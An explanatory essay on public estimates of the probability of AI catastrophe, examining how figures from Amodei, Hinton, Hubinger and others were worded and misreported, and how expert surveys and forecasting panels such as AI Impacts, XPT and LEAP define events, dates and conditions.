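# Estimating the risks and benefits of advanced AI: how a transparent public estimate could be made and reported

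## What is a public estimate of AI risk and benefit, and what would make it transparent?

A public estimate of AI risk is a published statement of how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause serious harm, up to human extinction. A public estimate of benefit does the same for good outcomes, such as new medicines or faster economic growth. Some of these estimates rest on surveys of more than a thousand researchers, others on step-by-step models of how a disaster would unfold, and many are simply numbers that people gave in interviews. Estimates for the worst outcomes range from a small fraction of one percent to near certainty.

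Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said at a conference in Washington in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). It was unclear from this whether "badly" meant that everyone dies, that a dictatorship takes over or that most people lose their jobs. He named no year and did not say whether he expected governments to step in. The two figures also add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for outcomes in between.

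People who repeated the number supplied the missing details themselves. Axios described the question as the odds that AI destroys humanity, but its social media post, which Windows Central reproduced, described it as the odds that AI "ends in disaster". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* called the outcome a "society-ending disaster". A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, cited the same remark in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) as a 25% chance of human extinction within "the next few decades", although the Axios report gives no time frame.

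The interviewer had asked Amodei for his "P(doom)", an informal term for someone's estimate of the probability that AI causes an extreme catastrophe. According to L'Express' *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité*, which cites the New York Times, the term originated with a programmer in Boston in 2009, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later popularised it. It became widely known in 2023, after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4.

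### What kind of number it is

Amodei's 25% is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person expects an event, given what that person knows. One way to interpret the number is as betting odds. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* gives the example of two sports teams that have never played each other. Someone who gives a team a 20% chance of winning should consider odds of 4 to 1 fair, because a $1 stake would win $4 one time in five and lose $1 the other four times. The 20% is not calculated from past results, and the same person may give a different number next week without having learned anything new.

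A frequency is a count of what has already happened. More than a million people out of roughly eight billion die on the roads each year, so the yearly chance for a person picked at random is about 0.01%, according to HuffPost's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη θα μας αφανίσει;*. Anyone's own risk depends on where they live and how much they drive. A weather forecast comes from a model that forecasters run every day, so they can check whether it rained on about 20% of the days they gave a 20% chance of rain. Probabilities of an AI catastrophe are based on neither a count nor a checked model, which is the main complaint in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*.

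All three look alike in print, though. The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, observes that a bare "10%" from an AI researcher sounds scientific, as if he knew something the rest of us don't. That warning is fair, but going back to adjectives would hide disagreements that numbers reveal. "I'm optimistic" can mean a risk below 1% to one speaker and below 20% to another.

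### Four things a risk claim has to fix

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' predictions were often too vague for anyone to hold them to account. His remedy, as the economist Tim Harford summarised it in the Financial Times in September 2026, was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford adds that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" if the forecast is the death of all humans. For AI, a measure and a deadline are not quite enough, because a risk claim has to specify the event, the date, the condition and what counts as "caused by AI". Each of these can change what is meant by a claim such as "there is a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe".

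A transparent estimate states exactly which event it covers. If one person gives a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2050, and another gives a 10% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, they disagree, and the first is more worried. Extinction would also kill at least a tenth of humanity, so a consistent person must give killing at least a tenth as high a probability as extinction, or higher. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out the strict biological sense of extinction, in which no living human remains. A disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not qualify.

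Thresholds for "catastrophe" differ even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold is the death of at least 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people. A study of 272 experts used thresholds such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, according to Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?*. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper counted a terrorist attack using AI as a major event if it killed or seriously injured at least 50 people or caused at least a billion dollars in damage. Measured in people, the highest of these thresholds is about 16 million times the lowest. Some claims have no threshold. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (November 2026) included a probability and a year, and the summary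 beneath it listed threats to human survival, critical infrastructure and livelihoods.

The date attached to an estimate can change when others report it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems to the goals people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk quotes him correctly but a few lines later gives the date for the same event as "by 2030". The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) also gives 2030 as the date for the "more than 10 per cent" chance.

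The slip makes a large difference. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years is a little over 4% by the end of 2030, and a 10% chance by the end of 2030 is about 22% over the ten years. If the danger grows as the systems improve, less of the decade's risk falls before 2030 and the two claims differ even more. On the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, where four AI models forecast the same catastrophe, the figure rises from 0.47% by 2030 to 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

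**The condition.** A conditional forecast is a probability that holds only if a stated condition is met. "If governments add no new rules, there is a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2050" is conditional. "All things considered, there is a 7% chance of catastrophe by 2050" is not, because the speaker has already allowed for whatever governments may do. One person can hold both views. Say she expects new rules with a probability of 70%, and puts the risk at 2% with them and 20% without them. Her overall figure is then

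0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%.

She could truthfully tell a reporter 2%, 7.4% or 20%, and the three headlines would make her an optimist, a moderate and an alarmist.

Real statements differ in this way. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown, according to a note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, has called the underlying risk "pretty high" but himself an optimist, because he expects people to rally as the danger grows, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). His optimism already takes that response into account. A low overall figure is therefore a bad argument against regulation, since the forecaster may have reached it by expecting regulation. A reader makes this point in a comment under Hanania's *Which Experts Should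 You Trust on AI Doom?*, and it seems plainly right.

Other conditions concern the technology. *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists several possible meanings of the term, including the chance that people die soon after someone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. That chance can be high even for someone who doubts that anyone will build one this century. Amodei has moved away from what he calls "unconditional probabilities". In an interview reported in the Hindustan Times article *Could AI kill humans?*, he said that the risk is very low on the right path and could be higher than 10% on the wrong one. He did not say how likely either path is, so his statement gives no overall probability.

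**The estimate depends on what counts as "caused by AI".** If a terrorist group asked a chatbot for help with a virus and the resulting epidemic killed a billion people, "AI systems that have escaped human control kill a tenth of humanity by 2050" would not cover the case, but "A disaster in which AI played a material part kills a tenth of humanity by 2050" would. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that everyday talk of doom includes both bad actors who use AI as a weapon and systems that escape control. The Forecasting Research Institute requires AI to be the "proximate cause", a legal term for a cause close enough to a harm to carry the blame, but people could still argue over whether the virus case qualifies. Its dashboard puts the chance of a catastrophe of that size by 2050 at 6% from AI and 8.5% from any cause. A loose enough rule for blame would push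 the AI figure towards 8.5%, even though the total risk would stay the same.

A claim that fixes all four can still be wrong. What it gains is that somebody could, in principle, find out.

### Many people, one figure

Surveys add another difficulty because many answers have to be reduced to one headline number. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size, and the mean is their sum divided by how many there are. If five people say 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median is 5% but the mean is 20%, because one person's answer is much higher than the rest. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a similar gap among 1,321 AI researchers who gave their probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. A writer could therefore truthfully report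 either that at least half of the researchers said 5% or less or that the average answer was about 16%, and could choose whichever better supports their case.

Either figure hides the spread, which can reflect one person's uncertainty or disagreement among several people. Someone who says "about 10%, but I could be talked into anything from 1% to 40%" is uncertain, and the width of her range shows how easily new evidence would move her. Members of a group can also disagree while each is quite sure of their own answer. In a December 2024 survey that Hanania cites, a quarter of the researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. This shows that the field is split, but not how firmly anyone in it holds a view.

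*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a study that measured both uncertainty and disagreement. The researchers asked 241 language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, the survey question. Each model gave a probability and a 90% interval to show its uncertainty. The models disagreed little. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower band than among human experts. The models have learned from much the same text and may just be repeating what people tend to write, so their answers should not be treated as 241 independent confirmations.

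### From a probability to a harm

Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the harm it would cause. A 1% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people gives 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 expected deaths, the same as a 50% chance of an accident that kills 20.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This is correct if he means 0.1 of a percentage point, say from 10% to 9.9%, since a thousandth of some eight billion people is eight million. If he means 0.1% of a 10% risk, the answer is about 800,000. The 0.1% is itself an assumption, and because the probability is multiplied by eight billion lives, an error too small to notice in a subjective estimate changes the result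 by millions.

### What makes an estimate transparent

An estimate is transparent if a reader can see the question, the method, the people asked, the evidence and the interests involved, and can then redo the reasoning. The last requirement is the hardest to meet. If the woman who estimated 7.4% in the earlier example publishes only that figure, a reader can only believe her or not. If she also publishes her 70% chance of new rules and her estimates of 2% with them and 20% without them, a reader who thinks new rules are unlikely can replace the 70% with 30%, get 14.6%, and see that they disagree with her about politics rather than about the technology.

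By this measure, the audience for Amodei's 25% learns who made the estimate and where his interests lie (his company builds the technology), but almost nothing else. The Forecasting Research Institute discloses much more. Its dashboard defines the event and dates, and the four models submit a short rationale and their key sources with each number, according to its project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). But a language model's written rationale may not reflect how it reached the number, so a reader can check the sources more easily than the reasoning. The estimate also needs its own date, because the models repeat the exercise every week. The Institute's launch post gave 6% for 2050 on 10 September 2026; Harford, writing within a fortnight, gave "less than 5 per cent".

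Forecasters should show the public how they reached their estimates, because governments may act on those estimates. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* points out that someone who announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years would have to show evidence before anybody acted on it. It then argues that a government has to justify restrictions to the people it restricts, and that if it relies on a forecaster's number, the forecaster has to supply the justification. The same surely applies to a decision to let a dangerous project go ahead because somebody's number was low.

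### Why the risk figure is not the decision

Even a transparent and accurate risk figure would not be enough to settle the decision, which also depends on the benefits. Claims about benefits need the same four parts as claims about risks, since saying that AI could go "really, really well" is as vague as saying it could go "really, really badly". Both estimates also have to assume the same conditions. Benefits that assume rapid development cannot be weighed against risks that assume a cautious pace.

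Whether a risk justifies stopping a project also depends on the alternatives. A 5% risk is a strong reason to stop if stopping lowers the risk to 1%, but a poor one if the work passes to someone more careless and the risk rises to 8%. Amodei makes a similar argument when he says that going too slowly would leave the wrong people in charge of the technology. His commercial stake in that conclusion doesn't make it false, but it is a reason to ask for the evidence. A single number also doesn't show what to prepare for. Harford retells the story of a mainframe computer company whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never asked whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles.

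Finally, it matters who would bear the harm. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that the people who bear most of the risk from AI are not the ones making the decisions, and she compared the executives to the bankers of 2008. A figure for expected harm leaves out this difference, because it is the same whether ten expected deaths are among volunteer test pilots or residents of a town that nobody consulted.

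## What do prominent people's stated odds mean, and how do they affect public debate?

Dozens of well-known people have given a probability of AI catastrophe, ranging from zero to more than 99%. Journalists often print these numbers side by side, as if everyone had answered the same question. In *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, IBTimes Australia called four of them "different numbers on the same claim", although one was the probability that all humans would die within ten years and another was the probability of a catastrophe for civilisation, with no date given.

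Some of the figures are hard to trace. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once told the publisher Mathias Döpfner that the risk of extinction was about 2%. That figure is second-hand, and when Altman later appeared on Döpfner's show in October 2025, he gave no number and called the risk "big enough to take seriously".

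Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on machine learning, has given several figures for several events. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*. Soon afterwards he gave 10–20% for "catastrophic harm", according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. In October he told the Guardian 10–20% for human extinction within the next few decades, according to the Chinese site DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). If these were careful estimates, catastrophic harm would get a higher figure than extinction. More likely he has one rough number in mind and applies it to different events in different interviews.

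| Speaker | Figure and event | Deadline | Occasion | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25%: things go "really, really badly" | None | Axios conference, September 2025 | What counts as "badly"; whether governments step in |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10%: AI kills all humans | About ten years | BBC Newsnight, September 2026 | How he would arrive at any number |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 10–20%: AI ends humanity | None | Abundance Summit, March 2024 | The date and the cause |
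| Sam Altman, OpenAI | About 2%: human extinction | None | Conversation with Döpfner | The date; whether he still holds it |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10%: AI kills all humans | Ten years | Post on X, September 2026 | How much more than 10%; what he assumes about regulation |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | 70%: AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity | None | New York Times, June 2024 | How much of the 70% is extinction |
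| Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | Below 0.01%: AI wipes out humanity | None | TechRadar, April 2024 | The date |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 0%: AI destroys the world | 2030 | Public remarks, September 2026 | Everything after 2030 |

Even a careful writer can change which event a probability refers to when repeating it. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) says Kokotajlo sees about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone. Kokotajlo may have said that more recently, but the 70% he gave in 2024 also covered disasters that leave survivors.

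The rows are also less independent than they look. Musk said in 2024 that he probably agreed with Hinton, so his 10–20% is mostly Hinton's number. On Newsnight, Hinton was responding to Hubinger's number, which the presenter had just put to him. In June 2024, Hinton told METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that his own impression was above 50%, but that he lowered it to 10–20% to account for other people's views. Averaging Hinton's 10–20% with his colleagues' figures therefore counts the colleagues' views twice.

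Huang attacked Hinton's figure on a podcast, saying, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026). The two men may disagree less about the next few years than this suggests. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2033 could put the risk at almost nothing by 2030 and at 10% by 2036. Almost nothing still differs from 0%, because under the rules of probability someone who starts at exactly zero can never raise their estimate, whatever the evidence. Huang's complaint also applies to his own number, since neither figure comes from an experiment.

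Hinton himself has told CNN that anyone who gives such odds is "really just making a wild guess". According to DoNews, he said in the Guardian interview that he was not predicting anything. He wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, and he compared it to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. This is a reasonable way to use a number, but it means his 10% and his 20% convey the same message, so it makes little sense to argue over the difference or use either in a calculation.

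### How one figure changed in the press

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. The post had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it.

Hubinger replied that Coxon was right. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. His ten-year period ends in September 2036, not 2030. In a follow-up he said that current models pose a low risk and that he worries about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. Financial Express noted that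 the estimate was his own and not Anthropic's.

Other journalists soon conflated the two posts. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's date and name, although the bullet points directly below it attribute each claim to the right man. The Irish Times also credited the forecast to a "whistleblower", and joked that a pension had little point if everyone might be dead by the next football World Cup.

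The word "decade" caused much of the trouble. "The next decade" means ten years from now, while "this decade" ends in 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts. In The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026), the line under the headline has "within the decade" and the article has "within the next decade". Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* has "this decade" in the summary at the top and the correct wording in the body. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* has both versions in its opening lines. Readers who stopped at the summary often missed the right date, which usually appeared later in the article. *AI could 'kill all humans' by 2036?* had the right date in its headline.

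On 11 September, Coxon gave his own estimate of 10% within ten years if the companies do not change course, according to TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026). When L'Express later credited him with 10% in ten years, it may therefore have been quoting him correctly, though it left out his condition. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), had already credited him with "more than 10%" that morning in Beijing, in a story it took from Business Insider. That figure appears to be Hubinger's, misattributed to Coxon.

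To compare the versions, suppose that the risk is the same every year. If the total risk over *T* years is *R*, the yearly risk is

1 − (1 − *R*)^(1/*T*).

| Version of the claim | Implied yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 10% within ten years | 1.0% |
| 10% by the end of 2030 | 2.4% |
| 10% by the 2030 World Cup | 2.8% |
| 10% by the end of 2029 | 3.1% |
| 30% within ten years | 3.5% |

The wrong date multiplies the yearly risk by two to three. The last row is there because Hubinger wrote "more than 10%", which sets a minimum but no maximum. If he meant 30%, dropping "more than" distorts his view more than any of the wrong dates do. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped those words and also added a condition, "without proper safeguards", that is not in Hubinger's post. Such a condition lowers the implied overall risk. If safeguards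 had a 50% chance of arriving and removed the danger entirely, the overall risk would be 5% over the decade, or about 0.5% a year.

None of these yearly rates should be taken as Hubinger's forecast for 2027. He thinks today's models are low-risk, so most of his 10% must fall later in the decade. Coxon also distinguished current risk from later risk on CNN, saying that "right now there's no risk of extinction", according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He also told the Wall Street Journal that things could be "out of control already" by the end of 2027, but that date is for losing control of AI systems, which could happen without anybody dying.

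Even among the accurate reports, many changed the wording slightly, to a more than 10% chance that AI "could" kill all humans. Read literally, this is a claim about what AI will be capable of. Hubinger almost certainly meant the chance that AI will kill all humans, which is a much stronger claim, because AI could have that capability and never use it.

### What extinction warnings do to public concern

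A common worry is that such statements distract people from the harms AI already causes. Sarah Shoker, a former leader of OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes this complaint in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press report published by the Los Angeles Times. She says talk of existential risk pushes aside dangers such as the military use of AI, which already kills people.

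In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present problems, such as bias, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. In every group, people worried more about present harms than about extinction.

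Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned what people read, so the differences are effects of the headlines rather than of who chooses to read them. This is good evidence against the idea that worrying more about extinction leaves people less worried about everything else. It is weaker evidence against Shoker's complaint, which is mostly about institutions, because an experiment on individual readers can't show how editors divide limited pages or how lawmakers divide limited time. People may well react differently to "AI could kill us all" and "there is a 10% chance that AI kills us all", but the experiments don't isolate the effect of adding a percentage to a warning.

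Polls can show how widespread concern is, but they are poor evidence of what caused it. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. The concerned share had been 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, and it reached 52% by August 2023. The public statement about extinction that hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed in May 2023 may have contributed to the 2023 rise, but so may ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022 and millions of people tried in the same months. Pew also asked about AI in daily life, not about extinction, so a person worried about her job would count as concerned.

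The same caution applies to politics. California's governor signed new AI transparency bills in the week of Coxon's resignation, according to the Los Angeles Times, but legislators had passed them before Coxon said anything. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders had already asked the companies to pause AI development. The warnings may still have influenced what politicians did next, since the Associated Press reported that Democratic governors were hurrying to show they took the danger seriously.

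Critics of the forecasts expect different harms from them. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that panic over them increases risk, because frightened people freeze or hand more power to those who promise safety. Kokotajlo, who shares Coxon's fears, has nearly the opposite worry. He told the Associated Press that the companies' talk of caution is a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will that has built up. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not test either claim, and either could be right.

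### Are the warnings sincere, and would that make them accurate?

Anthropic and OpenAI issued many of their warnings while preparing to sell shares to the public. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, said some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", IBTimes Australia reports. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the companies were building "a wall or a moat" by presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors. Conrad Stosz, who once led the US government's centre for testing AI models, pointed out that the companies were not asking for more oversight from that centre. They proposed to write their own auditing rules and choose who would grade them.

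Smith finds the marketing theory hard to believe. He imagines a salesman for a microwave oven that cooks the customer along with the food and has a 2 to 25% chance of destroying the human race. The argument is funny and fairly effective, but it works best for ordinary customers. An investor may take the same warning as a sign that the product is enormously powerful, and a regulator may take it as a reason to trust only a few large firms. Anthropic had gone public by November 2026, and Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, remarked that its investors could hardly say that Amodei hadn't warned them. The warnings evidently didn't prevent the sale of shares, but this doesn't show that they helped it.

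Alexander makes the fullest case that the warnings are sincere. He first cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad. He also points to Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. He then shows that the company leaders were worried before they ran companies. Amodei took part in a long debate about superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was already talking about the danger of an arms race and about getting rival organisations to cooperate. Finally, Alexander argues that if the warnings were a corporate plot, it would be an incredibly stupid one.

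Alexander is mostly right that these warnings are sincere. Amodei expressed his fear in a 2013 debate, so he can't have invented it to help sell shares in 2026. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity, which he would be unlikely to do to publicize a former employer. Alexander overstates Hinton's independence by describing him as unaffiliated with a major AI company, since Hinton had worked at Google for more than ten years and left only in 2023. But people can repeat a sincere belief when it is useful. The 2013 debate is evidence of what Amodei believes, but it doesn't explain why his company chooses to stress the danger at one moment rather than another. The Associated Press reported that the companies saw Coxon's post as a chance to present themselves as the cautious ones, which they could do even if he meant every word.

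Resigning shows that Coxon is convinced, but it can't show whether the risk is 10% or 1%. The leaders have been worried for a long time, which may even be a reason to discount their fears a little. People who thought in 2013 that AI might become powerful enough to end the world were especially likely to start AI companies, so the heads of those companies would be unusually worried whether or not the worry was justified. The unaffiliated researchers are Alexander's most useful evidence on accuracy, because their answers don't depend on a share price. But they have often read the same arguments as the company researchers, so their agreement counts for less than if they had reached their views independently.

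A financial motive doesn't make a forecast wrong. Hinton says that Huang has a large interest in selling more chips, and Alexander notes that LeCun, who is not worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. If a financial interest were enough to dismiss a forecast, we would have to dismiss Huang's 0% and LeCun's figure below 0.01% as well as Amodei's 25%.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, has a more basic objection. She told Scripps News that people must be able to prove or disprove scientific claims. Hubinger's claim has a date, September 2036, but if humanity survives until then, we will have learned very little about whether his number was right. Suppose someone today thinks the true risk over the decade is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01%. If humanity survives, the probability she gives to the 10% figure should fall only from 50% to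 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9999), or about 47%.

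## What do expert surveys and forecasting panels find, and how much depends on the wording?

A survey asks many people the same question, so its organisers know which event each answer refers to. That is seldom true of numbers collected from interviews. Most of the group estimates in the debate over AI risk come from four projects: a survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI; a 2022 forecasting tournament; a standing panel of experts who answer new questions every month; and a study of 272 experts led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland.

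Their results can still look inconsistent because the questions cover different disasters and dates. In a survey that ran in May and June 2026, the median expert on the standing panel gave a 0.08% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if the technology progresses slowly, and a 62% chance that AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050.

### Who answered, and what they said

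In December 2024, AI Impacts emailed survey invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in one of six leading AI research venues in 2023. About 10% (2,052 people) replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed those they had invited by mistake. AI Impacts published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old.

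The most widely quoted question is about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. It has no deadline, and a world in which everyone is alive but permanently powerless would count. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

Researchers' concern probably grew a little between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, but it didn't double, even though the median answer rose from 5% to 10%. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to give round numbers, and when many choose either 5% or 10%, the median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% because a few people changed their minds. AI Impacts used three wordings of the question in 2024, and across all three, 51% of the 1,489 respondents said 10% or more. If 25 of them had said 5% instead of 10%, the combined median would have dropped below 10%.

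The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had far fewer participants, but each did much more work. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. People applied to take part, and two analysts used publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert. Participants wrote down their reasons, argued in teams and revised their forecasts, and the Institute paid bonuses for persuasive arguments. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

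Three months of argument barely narrowed that gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active, and that participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore be about how fragile the world is in general, or just about how large a number feels reasonable for the end of the world. Another part concerned timing, since the superforecasters more than quadrupled their extinction figure when the organisers asked them to assume that someone builds human-level AI by 2070.

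The tournament is now mainly of historical interest, because forecasters stopped updating their numbers on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its two figures still circulate, but not always together. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reported that the tournament had put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%, but omitted the superforecasters' figure, which was about an eighth as high.

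The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which brings together AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and strong forecasters (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). In the panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Institute asked how likely AI is to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. A disaster that killed as many people gradually over 20 years would not count.

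The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers under two scenarios. Panellists answered once for each scenario. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers but no more. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid divided by slow |
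|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | About 12 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase. That fits the two later dates, but the ratio for 2030 is about 12. The 2030 ratio is sensitive to small changes in the experts' estimate, which was only 0.08%. Few people can tell a risk of 0.08% from one of 0.2%, and if the experts had said 0.2%, the ratio would have been 5 there too. The gap in percentage points grows over time, from less than 1 point in 2030 to 8 points in 2100.

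The forecasts don't quite show that slowing AI down would remove four-fifths of the danger. A world in which AI outperforms the best humans by 2030 may also have fiercer competition between companies and fewer rules, and experts' risk estimates for that world include those dangers. Slowing the technology without reducing the competition might therefore help less. The panellists' written reasons do give some support to the idea that speed itself adds danger, since optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed over whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

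The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe of this size from any cause. With rapid progress, the median estimate was 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI. The Institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that the technology is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without AI is hard to picture. If they're right, it makes less and less sense to ask how much of the risk comes from AI, and their high shares partly reflect how they attribute catastrophes to causes. The Institute's post doesn't give the number of experts behind these medians or the response rate, so they are harder to weigh than the AI Impacts results.

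The fourth source is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasoning before they revise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026) reports three rounds in late 2025 with 272 experts, who came from 37 countries according to IDM. The experts included university researchers, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and risk managers from large companies. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, from loss of privacy to weapons, they divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

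They did this for the years 2025 to 2030 under two assumptions. If organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no safeguards aimed at AI, 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. If they make reasonable, cost-effective efforts, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Even then, all 24 stayed above 5%. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, most established frameworks for managing risk would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". Whether that label applies here depends on what the study means by a catastrophe.

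### Why one 10% is not another

The four projects use very different thresholds, and three of them have produced a 10% that somebody could put in a headline.

| Source | What has to happen | By | Assuming | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No deadline | Nothing | 10% (median) |
| XPT, AI experts | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Nothing | 3% (median) |
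| LEAP, experts | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Rapid progress by 2030 | 10% (median) |
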